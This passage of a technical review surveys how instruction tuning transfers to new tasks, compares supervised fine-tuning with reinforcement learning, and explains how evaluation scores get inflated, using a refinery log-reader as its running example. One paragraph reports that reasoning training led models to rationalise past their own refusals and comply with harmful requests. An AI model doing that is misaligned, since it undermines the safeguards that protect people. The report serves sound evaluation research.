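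which is the original prediction. Both sets of coefficients fit every possible result equally well, so no amount of data from such mixtures can tell them apart.

Suppose source A adds 3 points of accuracy, source B subtracts 1, and size has no effect of its own. Now suppose instead that A adds 2, B subtracts 2, and each source adds 1 more point by increasing the size. Both accounts predict +3 for A alone, −1 for B alone and +2 for A and B together. The data show that A is worth 4 points more than B and that adding B lowers accuracy by 1 point overall, but they can't show how much of each source's effect is due to size.

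It follows that a line fitted to accuracy against size has a slope of

Σ_S w_S β_S, where w_S = Cov(z_S, d) / Var(d)

The weights w_S sum to one because the covariances of each z_S with d add up to the variance of d. If every source appears equally often at every size, the weights are equal and the slope is the average β. In the example, the slope is +1, so accuracy rises with size on average even though B lowers it.

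Given this result, the FLAN and Flan Collection curves show only that the average added task helped. Many individual tasks could have hurt performance. Allowing for interactions between tasks doesn't solve this problem, because a curved effect of the number of tasks can't be distinguished from the average interaction. The number of tasks may still matter.

The order in which a developer adds tasks can also change how performance varies with the number of tasks. Longpre and colleagues drew their subsets of tasks at random. *SMART* (2024) describes a method that picks the most representative tasks first. With this order, performance peaked after a few tasks and then fell as more were added.

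### Tasks that help and tasks that interfere

Siboni and Rostami report each source task's effect relative to an average source, so a positive number means that accuracy on the target task is higher with that source than with an average one. The table gives the effects, in percentage points, for four pairs of tasks on Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study.

| Tasks A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
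|---|---|---|
| A: definitions; B: multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| A: causal explanations; B: multi-hop questions | +2.55 | +10.71 |
| A: methodological critiques; B: multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |
| A: methodological critiques; B: causal explanations | −2.37 | +3.11 |

Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but adding multi-hop questions to a training mixture slightly lowered accuracy on definitions, by 1.9 points. The effect of one task on another clearly differed from the reverse effect in 14 of the 28 task pairs on this model, and in 13 on Mistral-24B, which comes from a different developer. The two effects clearly had opposite signs in only three pairs on this model and four on Mistral-24B.

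Knowing which sources were present explained between 56% and 77% of the within-target variation in accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit, depending on the model and corpus. A linear term in the number of sources explained between 0% and 15%. Accuracy generally rose with size for causal explanations and critiques, but fell for definitions in both neuroscience experiments.

These estimates also led to better mixtures. For each target, the team dropped every source with a negative estimated effect and recorded a prediction before training on the rest. On Qwen3-32B, training on all seven other task types had raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Dropping critiques and both multiple-choice formats raised it to 34%. Most of the predicted gain came from dropping critiques. Six of eight such tests across models and corpora produced clear gains, and two produced small losses that could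 be noise. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change.

Choosing the sources most similar to the target worked less well. A similarity score is the same in both directions and doesn't indicate whether one task will help or hurt another. When the team used similarity to select five sources for multi-hop questions, the five included the critiques, and accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower than with the mixture chosen from measured effects. Similarity may be more useful when the goal is broad performance. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) compares mixtures of 25,000 examples. Weighting tasks by one measure of similarity, instead of equally, raised the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 35.0% to 41.0%, but weighting them by another measure lowered it to 34.5%.

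### How far to trust the estimates

In Siboni and Rostami's study, a program graded answers to open questions by converting each answer and a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini into vectors that represent their meaning. It marked the answer correct if the similarity exceeded 0.85. No person judged any of the answers. Similarity is a poor test of safety-relevant content because it may well treat "the valve was closed before the pressure fell" and "the valve was closed after the pressure fell" as a match.

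A change of format alone can also raise scores under the rule, because answers of more than one sentence get two chances to pass and single-sentence answers get only one. On Mistral-24B, dropping the interfering source appeared to raise accuracy on critiques by 8.6 points, but it also cut the share of answers longer than one sentence from 94.4% to 0.2%. The gain disappeared among single-sentence answers. The multi-hop gains of about 12 points on Qwen3-32B and 14 on Mistral-24B remained in the same check, so they are more credible.

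Dropping sources also gives each remaining source more examples, which could itself explain the gain. With seven sources, each gets about 857 of the 6,000 examples, and with four, each gets 1,500. But mixtures of three sources chosen by similarity had at least as many examples per source as the mixtures chosen from measured effects, and still did worse on multi-hop questions and critiques. The extra examples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although no run varied only the number of examples per source.

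The same examples can have different effects depending on their order. In an experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, training on critiques first and definitions last gave multi-hop accuracy about 9.6 points higher than the reverse order. The additive model has no term for order. When the team used its estimates to predict which order would be better, the prediction clearly held for only one of five pairs of sources.

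Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data, because the estimates agreed closely between the two model families (a correlation of 0.88) and reasonably well across five sizes of Qwen3. By contrast, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), which covers ten models trained on each of ten datasets, reports that the same two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another. Its datasets came from different sources, whereas Siboni and Rostami generated all of theirs with one model from one corpus, which may have made the effects more uniform. A developer therefore can't safely assume that estimates from one model apply to another.

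The estimates also didn't carry over well to a new subject. On a second corpus, of cancer immunotherapy abstracts, they correlated with the neuroscience results at only 0.28 to 0.55. That corpus also had far fewer training examples and test items, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the amount of data.

### When a count is informative

The string experiments and the transfer estimates seem to disagree about whether the number of tasks matters because they counted different things. Zhang's team drew rules at random, and no rule was likely to be much more useful than another, so little was lost by just counting them. Every rule also called for the same operation, so a new rule is closer to a new input than to a new type of task, and the threshold of 400 is weak evidence of how many real tasks a model needs. Siboni and Rostami had only seven sources for each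 target, which required quite different skills, so a single source could cancel the benefit of the rest.

Public instruction collections fall somewhere in between, with hundreds of tasks, many of them near-duplicates. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) applies an automatic weighting method to 309 tasks. The resulting mixture uses 206 of them and leaves out the other third. Its weights are about as spread out as an equal split among 180 tasks. The method relies on estimated relationships between tasks, so leaving a task out is not evidence that including it would have done harm.

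Transfer to unforeseen tasks can't be measured, because estimating a source's effect on a task requires test questions for that task. A developer who drops a source to improve a known task can't check whether it would have helped with an unknown one. In Siboni and Rostami's tests, the selected mixtures scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than the mixture of all seven sources. A broad mixture is therefore still the better bet when the task is unknown, as long as the training tasks differ in kind.

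The same measurements give an assessor a reason to ask for new tests whenever the task mixture changes. Suppose the supplier of the refinery's log reader adds methodological critiques to the mixture because another customer wants them. The log reader could get worse at its job, even though the log task hasn't changed and the total number of tasks has gone up. Judging whether a pipe is safe to open may require combining a valve record with a pressure reading, and in Siboni and Rostami's experiments, adding critiques made models markedly worse at combining two pieces of evidence.

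## What does the model learn that carries over to a new task?

Transfer measurements show which training tasks help with another task, but not what the model learns from them that improves its performance. When nobody can test a task in advance, any reason to expect the model to succeed at it depends on some idea of what carries over.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The model may learn to work out from an instruction's wording what it has to do. It may learn what answers look like, for example that an entailment question calls for "yes", "no" or "impossible to say". Or it may learn very little, because tuning mainly brings out abilities acquired in pretraining. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

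The three explanations of what instruction tuning does lead to different expectations about failure. Suppose a refinery uses a model to check its log, and changes the rule so that the model may answer "yes" only if a second person has signed. A model that has learned to follow instructions should apply the new rule, and the main risk is that it misinterprets the wording. A model that has learned only answer formats will go on answering "yes" or "no" without applying the new rule. If tuning only brings out existing abilities, success depends on whether pretraining taught the model to keep track of who signed what.

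### Training with the instructions stripped out

FLAN's ablation suggested that the wording of instructions contributes something. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this more directly on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. They reduced the task definitions to a list of allowed labels for classification tasks and removed them entirely for tasks that call for free text. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well on held-out tasks as models that had the full definitions.

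However, the prompts also contained two worked examples in both training and testing. A model could infer the task from those, so the result doesn't show that a definition is useless when there are no examples.

In a separate experiment, the pair kept the definitions but gave each training prompt an example with a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, models trained this way scored almost the same as models trained on correct examples. With 200, the models trained on correct examples scored slightly higher. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered every model's score, so the models did use examples at test time.

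On classification tasks, the untuned model got 12.8% right, mainly because only 27% of its answers were permitted labels. Tuning on a single example per task raised the share of permitted labels to 97% and accuracy to 43%, about the same as picking a permitted label at random (42.6%). With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned a little more than the format.

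Format also explains part of T0's poor score on the same benchmark. Only 65% of its classification answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%.

A runtime check that accepts any permitted label would have passed 97% of the answers from a model that did no better than chance.

Kung and Peng repeated the definition experiment on LLaMA, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. Training it with stripped definitions lowered its score by about three points. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Without any further training, removing the definitions from its test prompts lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, even though each prompt still contained an example, so Alpaca was using the definitions. This may be because its training instructions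 were much more varied, but it also differed from the T5 models in size and pretraining.

### How little tuning is enough?

If instruction tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, a small number of examples should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Three quarters came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People then compared the tuned model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred its answers to those of a same-size model tuned on 52,000 examples more often than the reverse, and rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

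"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. This combines the explanation that tuning teaches format with the explanation that it brings out existing abilities. Both can be true, since a model may need to learn the format before it can show the ability.

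LIMA also did reasonably well on unfamiliar requests. Zhou and colleagues examined its answers to 20 prompts whose format resembled nothing in the training data, and judged that four failed. This small sample is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 6% and 44%.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on only the answers from the LIMA dataset, leaving each instruction blank. A judge model then compared its responses with those of a copy that had received normal instruction tuning. The answer-only model won 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won only 2.4% against the same copy.

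Answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction, so it must have learned this in pretraining. The team checked by asking how often

p(answer | instruction) > p(answer′ | instruction)

where answer′ is a good answer to some other instruction. This held 80.4% of the time for the untuned model and 77.4% for the tuned one. An untuned model may still not answer, because a continuation that is no answer at all, such as a second request, can be more probable than either.

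Training could help even when the answers didn't suit the test. A model trained only to write poems from titles won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests, and one trained only on maths problems won 23.7%, but training on lists of chess moves didn't help. An untuned model combined with three handwritten rules won 24.4%. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

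Llama 2's developers may have included instructions in its pretraining data, which would make these results less surprising. But answer-only training worked equally well on OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any. The results are still limited, because a model that wins 23% of comparisons loses most of the rest, and the test used general requests, where roughly following the instruction is often good enough.

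Hewitt and colleagues' result is awkward for safety engineers because it means that narrow training does not limit what a model will attempt. A model trained only to read shift logs could well produce a plausible isolation procedure for anyone who asks, even if its supplier expects it to do nothing else.

It is less clear whether all this confirms the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree, and do not measure how much of tuning is superficial. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), some supporters cite how few examples are necessary, others how few parameters have to change, and others what a prompt can do alone. Without precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", critics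 and supporters can easily mean different things by the same claim.

### Imitation and reward

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two objectives. The supervised one is the instruction-tuning objective in shorter notation: training maximises the average of log π(y* | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and y* is the reference answer. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of

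r(x, y), with y drawn from π(· | x)

where r is a reward, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The two are closer than they look. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction

Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

and the direction for supervised training has the same form:

∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [1{y = y*} / π(y | x)] · ∇ log π(y | x)

The term in square brackets acts as the reward. It is zero for every answer except the exact reference, so a correct answer in different words gets no reward. It is largest when the model gave the reference answer a low probability, so training pushes the model most strongly towards unfamiliar text. Both properties could plausibly encourage memorising.

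In a widely used method called GRPO, the model gives several answers to the same prompt and training compares them. Each answer i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one of four answers is right, it scores about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Does supervised training only memorise?

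In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks whose rules they could change. In one, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model had to follow a route through a city. Its available moves were compass directions in training, but "left", "right" and so on in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

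With the new directions, accuracy per step on the text version of the route task started at 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3%. On the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success from 11.5% to 15.0% and supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. Both effects were larger, in percentage points, on the route task. Chu and colleagues gave the model supervised training before reinforcement learning, and report that it needed this to produce answers in a stable format.

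A model can fail such a test because it can't do the task or because it ignores the new rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these causes using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that renamed the commands, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Success fell from 98% to zero on Qwen, one of the two models. When the team kept the same prompts but scored the answers by the old names, success returned to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the command names in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

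The fix was to replace the command names with random words in every training example, so the model had to look up the names in the prompt. The table shows Qwen's success rates in per cent. "Worked reasoning" means the training answers included the steps leading to each move.

| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed commands | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 35 | 19 |
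| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 33 | 9 |
| Worked reasoning, fixed prompt | 100 | 22–80 | 57 | 28 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97–100 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning after supervised training | 90 | 55–76 | 36 | 10 |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the command names but did not help it solve harder puzzles. It needed worked reasoning for that, and even then it solved fewer than half of the hardest ones. Learning to read an instruction is evidently separate from learning to carry it out. As in the string-rewriting experiments, the model learned the general operation only when the training data made a shortcut useless.

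In the card game, worked reasoning was enough for about 90% success when the face cards changed to 5 or 7, even with a fixed prompt, so varied prompts are not the only remedy.

These results are good evidence that supervised training can generalise to a changed rule, but weaker evidence that it matches reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from a model that the team had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The study covers two tasks and two models. On the second model, Llama, reinforcement learning is a weak baseline because it reached only 43% on the original Sokoban puzzles. Lin and colleagues also report the version of each model that did best on average across these tests, and nobody could choose a version that way for an unforeseen task.

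### Conditions for wider transfer

A new subject is a much bigger change than a new command name. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions and tested them on programming, science and other tasks. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved at maths but gained little or got worse on other tasks, as earlier work had found. After eight passes, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

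Scores on several of these tests first fell and then recovered. Answers were longest when scores were lowest, and early in training the models often tried one failed approach after another. They seem to have learned to match the length of the worked solutions before they learned the method. A team that stopped training before scores recovered would have concluded that supervised training doesn't transfer.

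Data quality also mattered. When the same problems came with short human solutions of uneven quality, the programming score fell to 20.4%. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. Ren and colleagues attribute this gain to habits such as checking a result and backing out of a failed attempt. In vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning partly to the training data, and proposes filtering the examples to close it.

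Training on long maths solutions also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Phrases that rationalise answering, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses to such requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including their own refusals. If so, a model that reads logs might also become too ready to find an answer when it should say "impossible to say", though the study did not test that.

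The comparison between supervised training and reinforcement learning now looks less one-sided than the 2025 slogan implied. With the same starting model, problems and number of updates, Ren and colleagues found supervised training better on all five reasoning tests, though the two methods used different amounts of computation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found reinforcement learning better on new combinations of familiar parts, such as "jump twice and turn left" when each half had appeared only in other commands during training. Most of the gains were a few percentage points, for example from 81.1% to 83.9% on one set of sentences.

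Fu and Liu also let each model answer a question several times and counted a success if any answer was right. With enough attempts, the supervised model did about as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, which fits the idea that training brings out existing abilities. That improvement is still valuable in a component that gets only one attempt.

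### Looking inside the model

All of this evidence comes from inputs and outputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They trained two copies of each starting model on the same maths data, one by supervised training and one by reinforcement learning. They then used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activity of several models using one shared list of features. Each feature is a recurring pattern of activity, and only a few are active at a time.

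Supervised training quickly added many features that the starting model lacked and suppressed some that it had. Reinforcement learning changed less, which matches the test scores. On five non-maths tasks, reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores by less than five points, while supervised training cut its score on commonsense questions from 77.6% to 30.1%. For this model, "RL generalizes" mostly means that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing abilities than supervised training did.

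To find features behind successful transfer, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They kept the features that were markedly more active in the reinforcement-trained model on all five tasks, which left 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Forcing them to a high value in the starting models, without further training, made those models answer 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the starting models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

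The choice of questions makes these effects hard to interpret. The starting model had answered every question wrong and the reinforcement-trained model had answered every one right, so any disturbance could only raise the first model's score and lower the second's. The tasks are multiple-choice, and a model answering at random would get roughly 20% to 25% right. Four of the ten reported gains were below 25 points. The larger gains are harder to explain this way, and the team saw effects in the same direction on two further tasks. But the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the features tested.

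### When pretraining did not supply the ability

Most of this evidence suggests that instruction tuning draws heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, and that the model also learns to read instructions if its training rewards doing so. Neither helps much with a task that requires something the model never learned. Having learned the answer format makes this worse, because a model that can't do the task will still produce an answer that looks right.

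A fact the model lacks is easier to supply in the prompt than a skill it lacks. If the refinery uses a private code for a locked valve, the operator can explain the code in the prompt, and a model that reads instructions can apply it, as the Sokoban models did with renamed commands. But if judging the log means tracing how pressure could reach the pipe through six connected valves, a clearer instruction may not help, just as varied prompts did not help with the harder puzzles.

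More training may not help either. When Ren and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the same maths data, it improved little or not at all on any test and kept producing long answers. Size alone doesn't reliably predict which models will benefit. InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, gained almost nothing in maths from the arithmetic game that had helped the smaller Qwen models, and the researchers suggest that it lacked the background knowledge to apply the method. More fundamentally, reinforcement learning can only reinforce right answers that the model already gives some of the time. Lin and colleagues found that their untuned models rarely earned any reward, so they first had to give them supervised training on worked reasoning.

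These are cases of weak ability, and none of the studies establishes that a skill was wholly absent from pretraining, which would be hard to show for arithmetic and common puzzles. The conclusion about new skills is therefore an extrapolation. An assessor without access to the pretraining data could sample many answers and check whether any are right. That works for a task like writing out an isolation sequence, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It doesn't work for a model that reads logs and answers "yes" or "no", because the model could easily give the right answer by chance.

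## How is performance on unseen tasks measured, and what inflates the scores?

Lucky guesses can make a score overstate how well a model will handle a new task, and so can the way the test is designed. Testers choose which tasks to hold out, how to word the prompts, how to mark the answers and how to average the marks, and some of these choices can change a result by ten points or more. A score can also be too high because the training data contained the test questions or other examples of the same task.

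### From a split to a score

The split between training and test tasks determines what a good score shows. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether models improve with experience of business tasks, has five training tasks and five test tasks for each simulated business. Its designers warn that a model may improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, and that a lack of improvement doesn't show the model can't learn if the two sets have nothing in common. They therefore write down in advance what should carry over to each test task and what will change.

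Leakage between training and test data can also inflate scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how models exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes a common form in which cases from the same source end up in both sets. For example, a refinery might tune its model on Monday's log and test it on Tuesday's. If the same crew wrote both logs about the same repair, the model may do well on the test just by recognising the job.

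To mark the answers, testers can either rank a fixed list of options or read what the model writes. Ranking selects

ŷ = argmax_o log p(o | x)

where x is the prompt and o runs over the permitted answers. Long options are at a disadvantage, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so some testers divide the log-probability by the option's length.

When testers rank the answer options by probability, the model doesn't have to generate an answer. For one log, it might give "no" a probability of 5%, "yes" 2% and "impossible to say" 1%, with the other 92% spread over openings such as "The log records". If "no" is right, ranking marks the model correct, although in deployment it would usually write a summary instead. Ranking is a fair measure only if the deployed system also restricts the model to the listed answers.

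When a model responds in free text, scoring requires a rule for finding its answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a paper on building and testing a family of openly released models, describes one such rule for multiple-choice questions. The scoring program searches for the exact phrase the prompt requested, then for looser phrases, then for the last letter in brackets, and finally for the last capital letter standing alone. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, accepting several answer formats instead of one sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points.

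Lenient marking makes sense if a person will read the answer. But if the refinery's software accepts only the bare word "yes" or "no", an assessor should mark the model's answers with that software.

An average can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. Suppose a model gets 98% of 900 routine logs right and 60% of 100 unusual ones. The average over all logs is 94.2%, but the average of the two group scores is 79%. Lambert and colleagues average the scores of groups of questions in their tests, whereas the published evaluation of Llama 3.1 on one of the same benchmarks averaged over individual questions.

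### One model, three verdicts

The wording of the instruction can affect the score as much as how the answers are marked. Suppose the refinery requires 90% accuracy and already has a keyword-search program that reaches 80%. Testers write five instructions with the same meaning and run the model on the same 200 logs with each. The table shows invented results for the best, median and worst wordings.

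| Wording | Correct answers | Wrongly answered "yes" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 94% | 9 logs | Meets the requirement |
| Median | 87% | 4 logs | Fails, but beats the existing program |
| Worst | 71% | 2 logs | Worse than the existing program |

All three verdicts accurately describe the same model. The wording that scores best also produces the most dangerous errors, but its score doesn't reflect this because accuracy counts a wrong "yes" the same as an overcautious "impossible to say".

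The appropriate score depends on who will write the instruction. If engineers fix the wording in advance, they can choose the best one and then test it on fresh logs, because its score on the logs used to choose it will probably be too high. If operators type their own instructions, the score with the worst wording matters too. FLAN's counts are based on the best wording and T0's scores are medians across wordings, so the two are not directly comparable.

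Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured how much models depend on familiar wording. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote 319 new instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench. The team compared these with instructions from the models' own training collections. All five models in the main comparison did worse overall with the new wordings, by 2.2 to 5.6 points.

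The losses were uneven. On MMLU, four of the models lost less than a point or gained slightly, but on BIG-bench tasks with several categories, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. The new MMLU instructions were closer to familiar ones in the model's internal representations, which may explain the smaller losses. New wordings also made results less consistent. On BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation for an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points.

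Sun's team then gave this Flan-T5 familiar instructions that belonged to an unrelated task but called for the same answer format. On average across seven datasets, it did better with these than with correct instructions it had never seen. This fits the evidence that tuning teaches answer formats before it teaches a model to read instructions. Larger versions of Flan-T5, up to 11 billion parameters, were no less sensitive to new wordings. The study doesn't show whether today's much larger models have the same weakness.

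Changing the prompt can even reverse a ranking of models. Lambert and colleagues tested models on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of algebra and arithmetic questions, using one prompt that gave worked examples in a style designed for untuned models and another that explained the task and the answer format, as a user might. An earlier Tülu model narrowly led Qwen 2.5 7B with the worked examples, by 21.7% to 21.2%, but trailed it with the explanation, by 13.6% to 54.7%.

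### Contaminated items and contaminated tasks

Item contamination means the test questions themselves are in the training data, so the model may recall the answers. Task contamination means the training data contains other examples of the same task, so the model has already seen the task even though the test questions are new to it.

Suppose the refinery tests its log reader on private logs, but the developer trained the model on thousands of entailment examples. The score still gives an assessor a fair estimate of how well the model judges logs like these, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would check a handwritten permit, a task it wasn't trained to do.

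Developers often look for contaminated test items by searching for word sequences that also appear in the training data. *BAITBENCH* points out that this search misses paraphrased questions, and that test material can also enter the training data through other datasets derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Such a check requires access to the training data. It also targets reused problems, so a developer could pass it after training on many other problems of the same type.

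In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for contaminated tasks by checking whether each dataset came out before or after the developer collected the model's training data. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset came out before collection in 136 of the 192 pairings and afterwards in 56. For each pairing, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from giving every item the most common label. Models were significantly more likely to beat it on datasets that came out before collection, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

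Greater difficulty in newer datasets is unlikely to explain the result. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked the rest with a model trained on each task. Its accuracy showed no relation to the year of release (R² = 0.001). A later release date also doesn't guarantee that a dataset is uncontaminated. One financial dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3 before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used those queries in later training.

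The two researchers also prompted the models to produce training examples for each task. They counted only combinations of model and dataset in which the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no such examples. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these 51 combinations.

That figure does not show that instruction tuning fails on new tasks, because more than half of the 51 pairings involved models without instruction tuning, and the open models scored close to the baseline even on older datasets. A model's failure to produce examples when prompted is also weak evidence that its training data contained none. Li and Flanigan found eight sentiment examples in Alpaca's tuning data that prompting the model had not revealed.

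They also compared Alpaca and Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA, with LLaMA itself. Vicuna's tuning data contained 33 entailment examples, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on one entailment dataset. Alpaca scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA on sentiment, the task with eight examples. But Alpaca also gained 24.2% on a dataset for which the search found no examples, so contamination can't explain every gain. The dates are good evidence that contamination raised many zero-shot scores, but they don't show by how much.

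Most evidence on newer models concerns leaked test items or answers. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) applied a statistical test for contamination to seven models in many languages. The test flagged 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, an older paraphrase dataset, and 45.5% on MGSM, a mathematics dataset, but at most 1.7% on three newer datasets. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions and found them more accurate when the outcome was known before their training cutoff. The difference ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for a Claude Sonnet model.

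Two other studies found no clear advantage on older material. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could design and run experiments that rediscover published findings. After adjustment for difficulty, models based on o4-mini and GPT-5 did not do consistently better on findings from before their cutoffs, although the margins of error were wide. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) compared accuracy on weekly puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no significant difference (p = 0.129), though there could still be a modest one.

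One plausible reading is that leaked answers help most when a model only has to recall them, and less when it has to carry out a procedure. Either way, safety assessors should use test items that have never been public.

### Training every model on the test task

Keeping test items private doesn't prevent task contamination, because a model may have practised the task on other material. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them, since testers usually can't remove the earlier practice from a finished model.

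Suppose model A scores 80% on a task and model B scores 70%. After identical training on that task, A scores 84% and B scores 85%. A's initial lead probably came from better preparation for the task, and an operator who plans to train the model on it anyway has no reason to prefer A.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tests a method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no training data for the task. Before this step, models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the rankings were much more consistent. On two other benchmarks, the rankings agreed both before and after. These results support the idea that the models' unequal familiarity with the tasks had distorted some of the original comparisons.

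Training each model before testing makes comparisons fairer, but the results no longer measure zero-shot performance, which is what matters to an operator with an unforeseen task. Suppliers of commercial models also may not allow this training.

### Following instructions exactly

Another way to check for narrow preparation is to build a new test of the same skill. IFEval measures whether a model follows exact constraints on its answer, such as a maximum number of sentences. It uses 25 types of constraint, and a short program checks each one. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

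*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or mentioning at least a given number of people's names. The team made 300 prompts by adding these constraints to real user requests that had not been public, and people checked that each request and constraint made sense together. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B also scored below 50 on IFBench.

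Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the team deliberately included difficult constraints. A further experiment avoids this problem by changing only the number in a constraint. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, were tested on limits of 1 to 20. They scored consistently lower than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values removed the disadvantage.

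Training on varied constraints helped the model follow new ones. The team wrote 29 additional types of constraint for training, all different from the 58 in the test, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each constraint its answer satisfied. They started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares this starting model with the trained model and with a version whose reward also included a general quality score. AlpacaEval 2 is a later version of the open-ended AlpacaEval test.

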